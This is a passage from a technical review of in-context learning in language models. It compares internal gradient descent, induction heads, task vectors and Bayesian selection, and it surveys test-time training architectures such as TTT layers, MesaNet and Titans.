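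The special training narrowed the gap. The next table gives accuracy in percent for the version that trained on the correct answers, which performed about as well as the version that trained to imitate the prompted model. The last column is for models whose gradient step could change the weights only through added low-rank matrices, which can alter a layer's output in only a few directions.

| Task | Passage in the prompt | One gradient step, before special training | One gradient step, after | After, with low-rank changes |
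|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.7 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| Continuing Wikipedia text | 43.0 | 29.1 | 37.2 | 38.3 |

So a single gradient step can reproduce much of a passage's effect if training prepares the weights for it. But this preparation was specific to the task. Training on Wikipedia text raised the SQuAD score by less than one point, well within the margin of error. When the model had to absorb 16 passages in one step, its accuracy fell to 46.6%, even after training to do so. Ordinary pretraining evidently does not prepare a model this way, at least at this size.

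### Tests on newer models

The tests of 2022 and 2023 used models that are now old and small. Dai and colleagues tested two models, the larger with 2.7 billion parameters. Deutch and colleagues used the smaller of the two, and Shen and colleagues worked mainly with a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023. The later studies in this section use newer models, though not the strongest of 2026, and address different questions. None repeats the earlier measurements of attention or output distributions, so they don't show whether larger models would give the same results.

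The later studies add evidence on generalisation, meaning which new questions a model can answer after learning something. Two procedures that generalise differently can't be equivalent. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning.

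The clearest difference between fine-tuning and in-context learning involved reversed statements. The model was fine-tuned on sentences that name a fictional celebrity and then give a description, and was then tested on picking the name that fits a description. It scored close to zero because it favoured names it had been trained to produce. With the whole dataset in its prompt instead, it was nearly always right. The next-token loss helps explain this, since training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." makes the description more probable after the name but doesn't train the model to produce the name after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can look up either part.

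In-context learning also did much better than fine-tuning on syllogisms with nonsense words, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The gap was smaller on other tests. In a larger set of connected facts about invented categories, fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the set supported the same conclusion. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, prompting barely helped.

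These results count strongly against equivalence with ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't establish that the difference comes from the learning rule. A model can reread facts in its prompt while it answers, which it can't do with facts it learned through fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning caught up with prompting, and sometimes overtook it, when they added inferences to the training data that a model had drawn with the facts in its prompt.

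Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, ran the broadest comparison, using 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each model had to learn an artificial language whose strings follow nested grammar rules. These strings could not have been in any model's original training data, and the task had no instructions that a model could misinterpret. The score was how often a model assigned a higher probability to a correct string than to one with a single wrong edit, so guessing would score 0.5.

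Fine-tuning did better in this setting. Every model scored above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. With in-context learning from up to 32 examples, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. In-context learning also depended on which tokens made up the language, and it did worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same. On related languages with altered rules, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the closest language.

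Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the same strings are easy or hard for in-context learning and fine-tuning. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Some correlation is expected even before any learning, because both procedures start from the same model. If they were running the same algorithm, more data should not lower the correlation. However, fine-tuning had by then learned the language much better, which may explain part of the decline.

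Narnoli and Surdeanu compared in-context learning with two simple, standard classifiers instead of with fine-tuning. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B up to 30 examples from text classification tasks, and trained the classifiers on the same examples. One was logistic regression, which gradient descent can fit, and the other was nearest neighbours, which gives a text the most common label among similar examples. The language models' predictions matched those of nearest neighbours slightly more often than those of logistic regression.

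That is weak evidence against gradient descent, because the researchers had selected the examples for their similarity to each query, which suits a nearest-neighbour method. The two methods also overlap, since one gradient step from zero amounts to adding up labels weighted by similarity. The differences between datasets are more informative. With ten examples on AGNews, both classifiers and all three language models scored 88 or 89%. On SST-2, the classifiers scored 72 and 73%, while the language models scored between 90 and 93%. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that agreement was high when the examples were relevant to the query, and suggest that the models otherwise rely on what they learned in pretraining. An algorithm that starts from zero and uses only the examples has no such knowledge, so an internal model would have to begin with much of it in its weights.

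## Other mechanisms found in language models

Other accounts of in-context learning are supported by a kind of evidence from language models that the gradient descent account still lacks. Researchers have located particular attention heads and activations, then removed them or moved them to another prompt to see what changed. Some of these mechanisms may be alternatives to gradient descent, while others may be the same computation described differently.

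### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence by repeating what followed the current token earlier. After "Mr and Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", it makes "Dursley" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. At each token, the head must attend to the token that came next earlier in the sequence and raise that token's probability. Because the sequence is random, phrases memorised in training can't help.

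The induction mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the sequence "A B ... A", a head in an earlier layer copies the identity of each token into the vector of the next one, so B's vector records that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head's query matches the key at B, and the head copies B. A single layer can't do this, because the key at B would depend only on B. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each head blend a token's key with the previous token's key. With this change, one-layer transformers showed a sharp improvement in in-context learning, which they normally don't.

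Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Over 75% of the final amount appeared in a short window early in training, just as induction heads formed. In small transformers with only attention layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small transformers with feed-forward layers, but the researchers consider this only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main cause. They did no removal experiments on their largest models.

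Literal copying can't solve the toy prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →". The earlier arrows were followed by 3 and 6, so an induction head would promote those numbers, not 12. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models match by similarity instead of identity. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found an induction head that also handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the digit shows whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, compared with about a quarter if attention were spread evenly.

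### Copying as a gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues propose that induction heads are a special case of learning by gradient descent. If each token counts as an input and the next token as its label, an induction circuit has the same two stages as their two-layer regression transformer. The first stage pairs each input with its label, and the second takes a gradient step.

A short calculation shows how close the match is. Represent each token by a vector with a single 1, and let the internal model be a matrix $W$ that turns a token into scores for the next one. The text "A B A B A C A" contains six pairs of neighbours, and A is followed by B twice and by C once. After one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1, the scores after A are

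$$\Delta W\,e_A = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(2\,e_B + e_C)$$

so the step just counts what followed A. A softmax induction head that attends equally to the three tokens after an A outputs $\tfrac23 e_B + \tfrac13 e_C$. This is the exact least-squares fit, which gradient descent would reach only after many steps.

For literal copying, then, gradient descent and looking up earlier cases describe the same output, and removing the head can't establish which description is better. Their outputs would differ when token vectors overlap, as in matching by similarity, because further gradient steps would correct for similar but wrong tokens. To favour the gradient account, researchers would have to find later layers making that correction.

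### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran some of the missing experiments on larger models. They gave Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, examples with the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar". In the repetition task, "X H X H" is labelled Foo and four random letters are labelled Bar. Other tasks used patterns such as "V D D D" (recursion) and "X B V B X" (centre-embedding), or pairs of words such as a fruit followed by an animal.

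The researchers replaced the outputs of the strongest induction heads with their averages over ordinary text, and did the same for random heads in the same layers. Accuracy with 10 examples, in percent, was:

| Task | All heads intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
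| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Fruit and animal | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

Removing about 30 heads reduced accuracy on the letter tasks nearly to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also tested keeping the heads but blocking their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. This reduced accuracy on the letter tasks almost as much, which links the effect to the matching pattern itself.

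*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result on synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to use the context.

### Task vectors and function vectors

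In a second group of experiments, researchers transfer a task from one prompt to another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". They saved the activations at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on a different query, "Corn →", without examples, and replaced the arrow's activations at the same layer with the saved ones.

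They tried this on 18 simple tasks, including translation, plurals and capital cities, in models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the transplanted vector, the models reached about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with only 10 to 20% without it. The vector can also override examples. When the prompt showed how to pick the last item of a list but the vector came from a prompt about picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

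Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to particular attention heads. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the labels in new prompts, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest effect are now called function-vector heads. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the top 10 of its 448 heads into one function vector and added it to the activations at the last token of other prompts.

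They tested only queries that the model answers correctly with 10 proper examples. Average accuracy over six tasks, in percent, was:

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it. Adding a vector in the late layers has much less effect, which suggests that the vector starts a computation in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer.

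### Which heads matter for which measure

Function-vector heads and induction heads both attend to the labels of earlier examples, so removing one kind could damage the other. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% as both a function-vector head and an induction head. But the top function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads, so effects attributed to induction heads in earlier removal experiments may have come from function-vector heads.

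Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads that weren't also top function-vector heads hurt accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it a lot. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both few-shot accuracy and the fall in loss later in the context.

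The choice of tasks may explain more of the difference between the two results. Yin and Steinhardt mostly used tasks that a language model can already do, like antonyms and capitals, whereas Crosbie and Shutova used made-up labels, which force the model to use the examples. But Crosbie and Shutova didn't leave function-vector heads intact, so no one has yet separated the effect of the task from the effect of the overlap.

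In the Pythia models, induction heads formed around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads formed around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), a group that includes von Oswald, repeated the removal experiments in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They compared a standard 3-billion-parameter model with a looped one, which applies a block of layers twice, and a "grown" one, which starts shallow and gains depth by duplicating layers during training. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads more for the fall in loss. The looped and grown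 models relied on induction heads more than the standard one did. Reusing layers mainly strengthened copying in these models, even though it would also suit an iterative algorithm like gradient descent.

The labels for heads are also inexact. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects function-vector heads by how far their outputs depart from a predicted average. For one task, it selected ten heads, only two of which Todd and colleagues' method also selected, but the best vector from each set transferred the task equally well.

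### Why a compact code suggests selection

A task vector for capitals makes the model name the capital of a country that wasn't in the examples. Hendel and colleagues computed the vector without the query, so the fact must come from the model's parameters, and the vector only has to indicate which kind of fact to retrieve. Picking one of their 18 tasks takes just over four bits of information. When they converted the vectors into words, they found "English" for the French translation task and "capital" for the capitals task, though neither word was in the prompt.

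Still, a small internal model also has a compact code, which for the toy prompt is the weight 3. Hendel and colleagues describe the vector as the parameters of a function and the layers that compute the vector as a learning algorithm, but they don't specify the algorithm. It could be gradient descent.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples. One gradient step from zero is also a sum over examples, but it multiplies each label by its input before adding. If the task vector adds inputs and labels without multiplying them, it amounts to one composite example and loses information. The earlier regression examples, $(1,0)$ with label 2 and $(0,1)$ with label −1, average to $(0.5, 0.5)$ with label 0.5. This average gives the right answer of 1 for the query $(1,1)$ but no information about $(1,-1)$, for which the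 answer is 3. Such a vector could identify a familiar task but couldn't hold a general linear fit.

### Bayesian accounts

Bayesian accounts make the idea of selection precise. The model starts with a prior probability $p(t)$ for each task $t$, learned in training, and the examples in the prompt update it:

$$p(t \mid \text{examples}) \propto p(t)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, t)$$

The prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by these probabilities. Hendel and colleagues cite an early version of this idea by Xie and others, who explained in-context learning by modelling the training text with hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state determines what comes next.

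Suppose training contained only "add two", with a prior of 0.9, and "multiply by three", with a prior of 0.1. Each task gives its correct answer with probability 0.9 and any particular wrong answer with probability 0.01. The example "1 → 3" fits both tasks, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 for adding. The example "2 → 6" fits only multiplication and divides those odds by 90. Multiplication is now ten times as likely as addition, so the best answer for 4 is 12, even though no weight has moved gradually from 0 to 3.

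Bayesian inference and gradient descent can be compatible accounts of in-context learning. With a Gaussian prior over all weight vectors, as in the regression experiments, the Bayesian prediction is ridge regression, and gradient descent is one way to compute it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a related equivalence. With squared error, fixed features and a linear output, adapting parameters to the context and routing inputs according to the context both amount to kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on features of the input and context. The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts conflict only when the prior is limited to tasks from training, because the prompt can then only select among those tasks.

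### Separating recognition from learning

Researchers usually separate recognising a task from learning one by changing the labels in a prompt. Todd and colleagues' shuffled prompts give a first estimate. Of the queries that GPT-J answered correctly with proper examples, it answered 39.1% correctly with mismatched labels and 5.5% with no examples. A model that fitted the mismatched pairs would learn a wrong rule, so the increase from 5.5% to 39.1% must come from recognition. For example, a list of countries and cities suggests that the task is to name capitals, even when the pairs are wrong. The rest of the benefit depends on correct pairs, which could help the model learn the task or recognise it.

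Replacing the labels with meaningless ones is a stricter test, because the model can't have learned from its training text that "X H X H" is Foo. Crosbie and Shutova's results show that Llama-3-8B does learn such labels, with accuracy on the repetition task rising from 67.3% with five examples to 91.3% with ten. If training had already determined which distinction mattered, one example of each label would have been enough. Crosbie and Shutova also cite work by Wei and others in which larger models adapted to flipped labels. However, Llama-3-8B may have learned to recognise repetition during training and used the examples only to identify it as the relevant pattern.

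In the newest version of a related test, Kapl and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight labelled images and then a query. When every character had a permanent label, the networks first learned to use the examples and later relied more on memorised labels, as Singh and others had found in 2023. When the labels 0 and 1 changed at random from sequence to sequence, memorising was useless, and all four network designs reached almost 100% accuracy from the examples. So the training data largely determines whether a network recalls memorised labels or learns from the examples. But a network could also solve the task with random labels without gradient descent, through an induction-like match between the query and the most similar image.

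### Where the accounts make different predictions

The accounts differ most clearly on the following points, taking "selection" to mean a choice among tasks met in training:

| | Internal gradient descent | Induction heads | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuinely new function | Works if the internal model can represent it | Works if an earlier case has the right answer to copy | Falls back on a similar known task |
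| More examples | Accuracy improves until they determine the fit | Accuracy improves as closer matches appear | Accuracy levels off once the task is clear |
| Depth | Predictions improve over many layers | Two attention layers are enough for literal copying | Early layers identify the task and later ones apply it |
| What the activations contain | Weights or residuals that depend on the examples | The identity of the preceding token | The identity of the task |

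The small regression transformers learn weight vectors that were not in their training data, as expected if they implement gradient descent. Kapl and colleagues also found that small transformers trained on some formal languages could learn others from the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues' artificial grammars are among the closest tests of this ability in pretrained language models, which did better than guessing but far worse than fine-tuning.

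The evidence on depth fits selection better. Hendel and colleagues extracted the vector at every layer and found that it worked best at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models of different depths. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise describes the model as recognising the task midway through the forward pass. The layers before that point could still perform gradient steps, though this leaves fewer layers for them.

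Activations could provide the most direct test of whether a model selects a known task or fits weights to the examples. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task from different examples, and the vectors clustered by task. Both selection and fitting would produce these clusters, since any good sample of the rule "multiply by three" gives a fitted weight near 3. Tasks that vary continuously, such as multiplying by 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, would distinguish the two. Fitted weights should change smoothly with the multiplier and predict how the answer changes for every query, whereas a choice among a few known tasks should jump from one to the next.

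## Architectures that train an internal model by design

Some designers build an internal model into a network, along with a rule for training it during the forward pass. Researchers can directly measure how much this training helps and how much memory it needs, because they don't have to infer from the network's behaviour whether it happens.

These designs are related to dynamic evaluation, which fine-tunes a language model on each stretch of a text before the model predicts the next one. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model that updated its weights every 128 tokens did as well with a context of 512 tokens as an unchanging model did with 2,048. According to *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (Clark, Guu and colleagues, 2022), however, dynamic evaluation takes over three times the computation of ordinary inference. The paper's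 alternative, Fast Weight Layers, goes on top of an existing transformer and computes the gradient updates as linear attention. This takes little enough computation to be used during training as well, so training can adjust the slow weights to make good use of the updates. The Llama experiments with a single gradient step on a passage also showed that this preparation matters.

### Test-time training layers

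Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced all of a network's attention layers with test-time training (TTT) layers. Each head of such a layer holds a small internal model $f$ with weights $W$. When token $x_t$ arrives, the layer takes a gradient step and then uses the new weights to compute its output $z_t$:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W\,\|f(\theta_K x_t;\,W_{t-1}) - \theta_V x_t\|^2, \qquad z_t = f(\theta_Q x_t;\,W_t)$$

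The matrices $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$ correspond to the key, value and query matrices in attention. The internal model learns to map each token's key to its value, and the layer then applies this model to the query. The loss is self-supervised, meaning the targets come from the text itself.

The three matrices are slow weights, set by ordinary training on next-token prediction. This training therefore determines what the internal model has to learn, while the designers choose the learning rule.

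If $f$ is linear and $\eta = \tfrac12$, the update is the delta rule. If the layer instead starts from $W = 0$ and computes every gradient at those starting weights, the result is exactly linear attention, which amounts to a single gradient step on the whole text. As a compromise, Sun and colleagues compute the gradients for each group of 16 tokens in parallel, using the weights from the end of the previous group, so a text of 2,048 tokens gets 128 successive steps.

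At least in this architecture, taking many successive gradient steps evidently works much better than taking one. In a model with 125 million parameters, increasing the number of steps from one to 128 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. This was the largest gain from any of several changes that together lowered linear attention's perplexity from 15.23 to 11.09.

Sun and colleagues also recorded the internal loss at each token. Every step lowered it, and the advantage of the updated weights over the starting weights grew as the text went on. This loss measures how well the internal model fits the text, unlike the losses that Dherin and colleagues derived from their identity.

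The researchers tried two internal models. TTT-Linear uses a single square matrix. TTT-MLP uses a network with one hidden layer, four times as wide as its input, so its state is eight times as large as TTT-Linear's. The next table shows the calculated state sizes for their 1.3-billion-parameter model, which has 24 layers, a hidden size of 2,048 and 32 heads. The calculation assumes that the heads divide the hidden size equally and leaves out a few small vectors. For comparison, attention has to keep a key and a value for every earlier token, in what is called the key-value cache.

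| What the layer keeps | Numbers per head | Numbers in all 24 layers | Tokens whose keys and values take equal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear | 4,096 | 3.1 million | 32 |
| TTT-MLP | 32,768 | 25 million | 256 |
| Attention, after 32,768 tokens | 4.2 million | 3.2 billion | 32,768 |

At that length, the linear version holds about a thousandth of what attention holds, and the two-layer version holds 1/128. The computation per token also stays constant, while attention has to go through a longer list for each new token.

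Sun and colleagues trained TTT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and compared them with transformers and with Mamba, a recurrent network that also has a fixed-size state. With the same training compute and 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer had similar perplexity. On books, with 32,000 tokens of context, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while those of the transformer and both TTT models kept improving.

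With equal computation, TTT-MLP, which has the larger state, did worse than TTT-Linear in short contexts and better in long ones, as one would expect if a small state runs out of capacity. But it was slow in practice because the hardware had to keep moving that state in and out of memory. The case for TTT over attention depends more on its lower computation than on its accuracy. With 8,000 tokens, the transformer still had good perplexity at every model size, and it fell behind only when the researchers counted its extra computation.

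### Solving the whole problem at each token

A gradient step on the newest token can spoil what the internal model learned from earlier ones. The mesa layer, which von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues introduced in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, avoids this by finding the best fit to all the tokens so far. Its weights are

$$\hat W_t = \arg\min_W\; \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\zeta_{ti}\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 + \frac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(W\Lambda W^{\top})$$

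where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$. The factors $\zeta_{ti}$ reduce the influence of older tokens, and the second term penalises large weights, as in ridge regression. The layer's output for a query $q_t$ is then

$$\hat W_t\,q_t = G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t, \qquad G_t = \sum_i \zeta_{ti}\,v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad H_t = \sum_i \zeta_{ti}\,k_i k_i^{\top}$$

The layer can fit every past token without storing any of them, because the squared error depends on the tokens only through the fixed-size sums $G_t$ and $H_t$.

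Take three keys, $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$, with values 1, 1 and 0. After the first two, the delta rule with a step size of 1 has weights $(1.24, 0.32)$. It returns the right value for the second key but 1.24 for the first. The least-squares weights are $(1, 0.5)$, which return both values exactly. The third pair then creates a conflict that no linear model with two weights can resolve:

| Method | First key (should give 1) | Second key (should give 1) | Third key (should give 0) |
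|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Delta rule | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Mesa layer, without a penalty | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Softmax attention, scores multiplied by 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The mesa layer has the smallest total squared error of the three methods with a fixed state, but all its answers are slightly wrong. Softmax attention answers correctly because it still has all three pairs.

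The original mesa layer updated the inverse one token at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula. This became numerically unstable when the layer had to forget old tokens, and it could not run in parallel. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) report in *MesaNet* that at 400 million parameters the original layer took about ten times as long to train and had 23% higher perplexity. Their new version uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves $(H_t+\Lambda)\,q^* = q_t$ for the vector $q^*$ by repeatedly improving a guess, without ever computing the inverse. Each round multiplies one vector by $H_t + \Lambda$ and moves the guess in a direction that doesn't undo the progress of earlier rounds.

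The network trained with 30 rounds per token. At test time, stopping once the error was small enough gave the same accuracy with about nine rounds on average. Typically one or two heads in each layer need more rounds as the text grows, and these tend to forget almost nothing.

With $k$ rounds, the layer needs roughly $k$ times as much arithmetic as linear attention. Each head in MesaNet has keys of length 128, so 30 rounds take about as many multiplications as ordinary attention over 1,900 earlier tokens, and nine rounds about as many as over 600. Beyond those lengths, the exact solution needs less arithmetic than ordinary attention.

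### What a fixed state forgets

*MesaNet* also has the most controlled comparison between a state of weights and a growing memory. Von Oswald and colleagues trained models of almost a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, and changed only the layer that moves information between positions. The next table includes two transformers with limited attention, one to the last 1,024 tokens and the other to the last 64. DeltaNet applies the delta rule at every token, and its gated version can also discard old information. The memory column is calculated from the models' 28 layers, 12 heads and key size of 128. Recall is the average accuracy on six sets of questions about a text in the prompt.

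| Model | Numbers in memory after 2,048 tokens | Average perplexity | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 176 million | 13.79 | 52.3 |
| Transformer, last 1,024 tokens | 88 million | 13.97 | 40.8 |
| MesaNet | 11 million | 13.79 | 41.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 5.5 million | 13.87 | 39.5 |
| DeltaNet | 5.5 million | 14.05 | 40.5 |
| Transformer, last 64 tokens | 5.5 million | 15.85 | 26.7 |

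Compression works well for the amount of memory it uses. DeltaNet recalls 50% more than a transformer that has the same amount of memory and sees only 64 tokens. MesaNet does slightly better than a transformer with a 1,024-token window and eight times as much memory.

Even so, MesaNet scores ten points lower than the full transformer on the recall questions, although the two have the same average perplexity. Average perplexity does not reflect the difference because most tokens are predictable from nearby text. MesaNet predicts better than the transformer early in a sequence and worse later, with the crossover somewhere after the 512th token.

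Recall suffers for two reasons. First, as Schlag and colleagues pointed out, a linear internal model has limited capacity. With keys of length 128, it can't return the values of more than 128 unrelated keys without error, however well it trains. In the toy example, the limit was two. Second, a question often comes after the text it refers to, and by then a fixed-size state has already lost some of the details. Attention can select details from the text after the question arrives.

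Performance drops less on tasks that depend on a rule. Given 100 examples of how to unscramble words, MesaNet scored 10.1% and the transformer 7.0%. MesaNet did worse than the transformer at translation from 50 examples. The two were about equal on a test where small networks infer the grammar of an artificial language from sample strings. A rule takes up much less space than a list of facts, so a small internal model should be most useful for learning rules in context.

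At 4,000 tokens, longer than the texts used in training, MesaNet's average perplexity was 11.7, while the transformer's rose to 60.5. But the transformer had not received the extra training on longer texts that developers would normally add. Low perplexity is also poor evidence that a model remembers the beginning of a long text, because the transformer with a window of 1,024 tokens reached 12.0 without seeing anything further back.

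### Larger internal models

If recall fails because the state is too small, one remedy is to train a larger internal model and keep some attention beside it. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over a limited window with a long-term memory, a neural network that can have several layers. Its weights $M$ change with each token by gradient descent with momentum:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla\ell(M_{t-1};\,x_t)$$

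The gradient measures what Behrouz and colleagues call surprise, since it is large when the memory predicts the new token's value badly. Momentum carries some of that surprise over to the following tokens, which might otherwise barely change the memory even when they explain the surprising one. The full design also shrinks old weights to make room for new information, and the network sets $\eta_t$ and $\theta_t$ separately for each token.

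Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans beat transformers with the same window and came close to transformers that attend to the entire context. Titans also found a fact hidden in more than 2 million tokens, and did so more accurately than the baselines, according to the same paper. These results need independent confirmation. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, notes that the original paper came without code and left several design choices open, which made its results difficult to reproduce. Finding one hidden fact is also an easier test of memory than answering any of a hundred questions about a text. A fact that doesn't fit the surrounding text should produce a large gradient, so Titans are especially likely to store it.

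Other work updates part of a standard transformer instead of adding a separate memory. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat the last matrix of each feed-forward block as fast weights, so developers can add the method to an existing model without retraining it from scratch. They also replace the usual loss, which trains the internal model to reconstruct the current token, with one designed for predicting the next token. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also uses next-token prediction as the training signal, and it uses a formula to compute the weight change for the prompt before the model starts to answer.

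A feed-forward matrix is a much larger state than the combined heads of a TTT layer. With a hidden size of 768 and the usual fourfold expansion, it has 2.4 million entries, as many as the keys and values of 1,536 tokens in one attention layer. The state of a TTT-Linear layer is only as large as the keys and values of 32 tokens. But fast weights depend on the text, so a company serving many users at once needs a separate copy for each conversation, while all conversations can share the slow weights.

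Larger states also make the updates slower, so designers usually process tokens in bigger groups, which makes the learning rule cruder. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) gives a formula that keeps a separate learning rate and momentum for every token within a group. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the method performed about as well on ordinary text as earlier TTT models and models that mix in attention, and better on recall. It also found a hidden passkey over 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those in training.

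The slow weights need a lot of training to make use of such updates. According to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Feng and colleagues and a similar project called TTT-E2E reported their retrieval gains after tens of billions of training tokens. Training is difficult partly because the network must store information long before it needs it. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) addresses this by adding questions about earlier text during post-training, but not at test time. The questions teach the slow weights what to write into memory.

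### How much carries over to ordinary transformers

These networks show that training an internal model in the forward pass is useful, and that its compute and memory needs are manageable when the architecture is designed for it. The second finding doesn't apply to ordinary transformers. A TTT layer computes its gradient with operations written for that purpose, but Transformer in Transformer has to simulate them with standard layers, which is why it is so much larger than its internal model.

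The usefulness of an internal model also does not imply that ordinary training would produce one. A network with a fixed-size state has to compress its context, and fitting a model is a good way to do it. Softmax attention keeps every token, so a transformer has much less need to compress. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) cites evidence that transformers, without changing their weights, adapt to a text better than recurrent networks do, which leaves less room for dynamic evaluation to improve them. This evidence is equally consistent with transformers training a model internally and with their simply looking up what they need.

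The term "test-time training" (TTT) also covers ordinary attention, so a layer can be called a TTT layer without training an internal model by gradient descent. Sun and colleagues prove that softmax attention is a TTT layer if the "learner" is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a form of kernel smoothing. This learner only stores its training data, so it has no weights to update with gradient steps.

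The two kinds of network are also being combined in practice. According to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 language models use both softmax attention and Gated DeltaNet layers. The Gated DeltaNet layers are designed to update a linear internal model with a gradient step at every token. What the attention layers do is still an open question, as in any other transformer.
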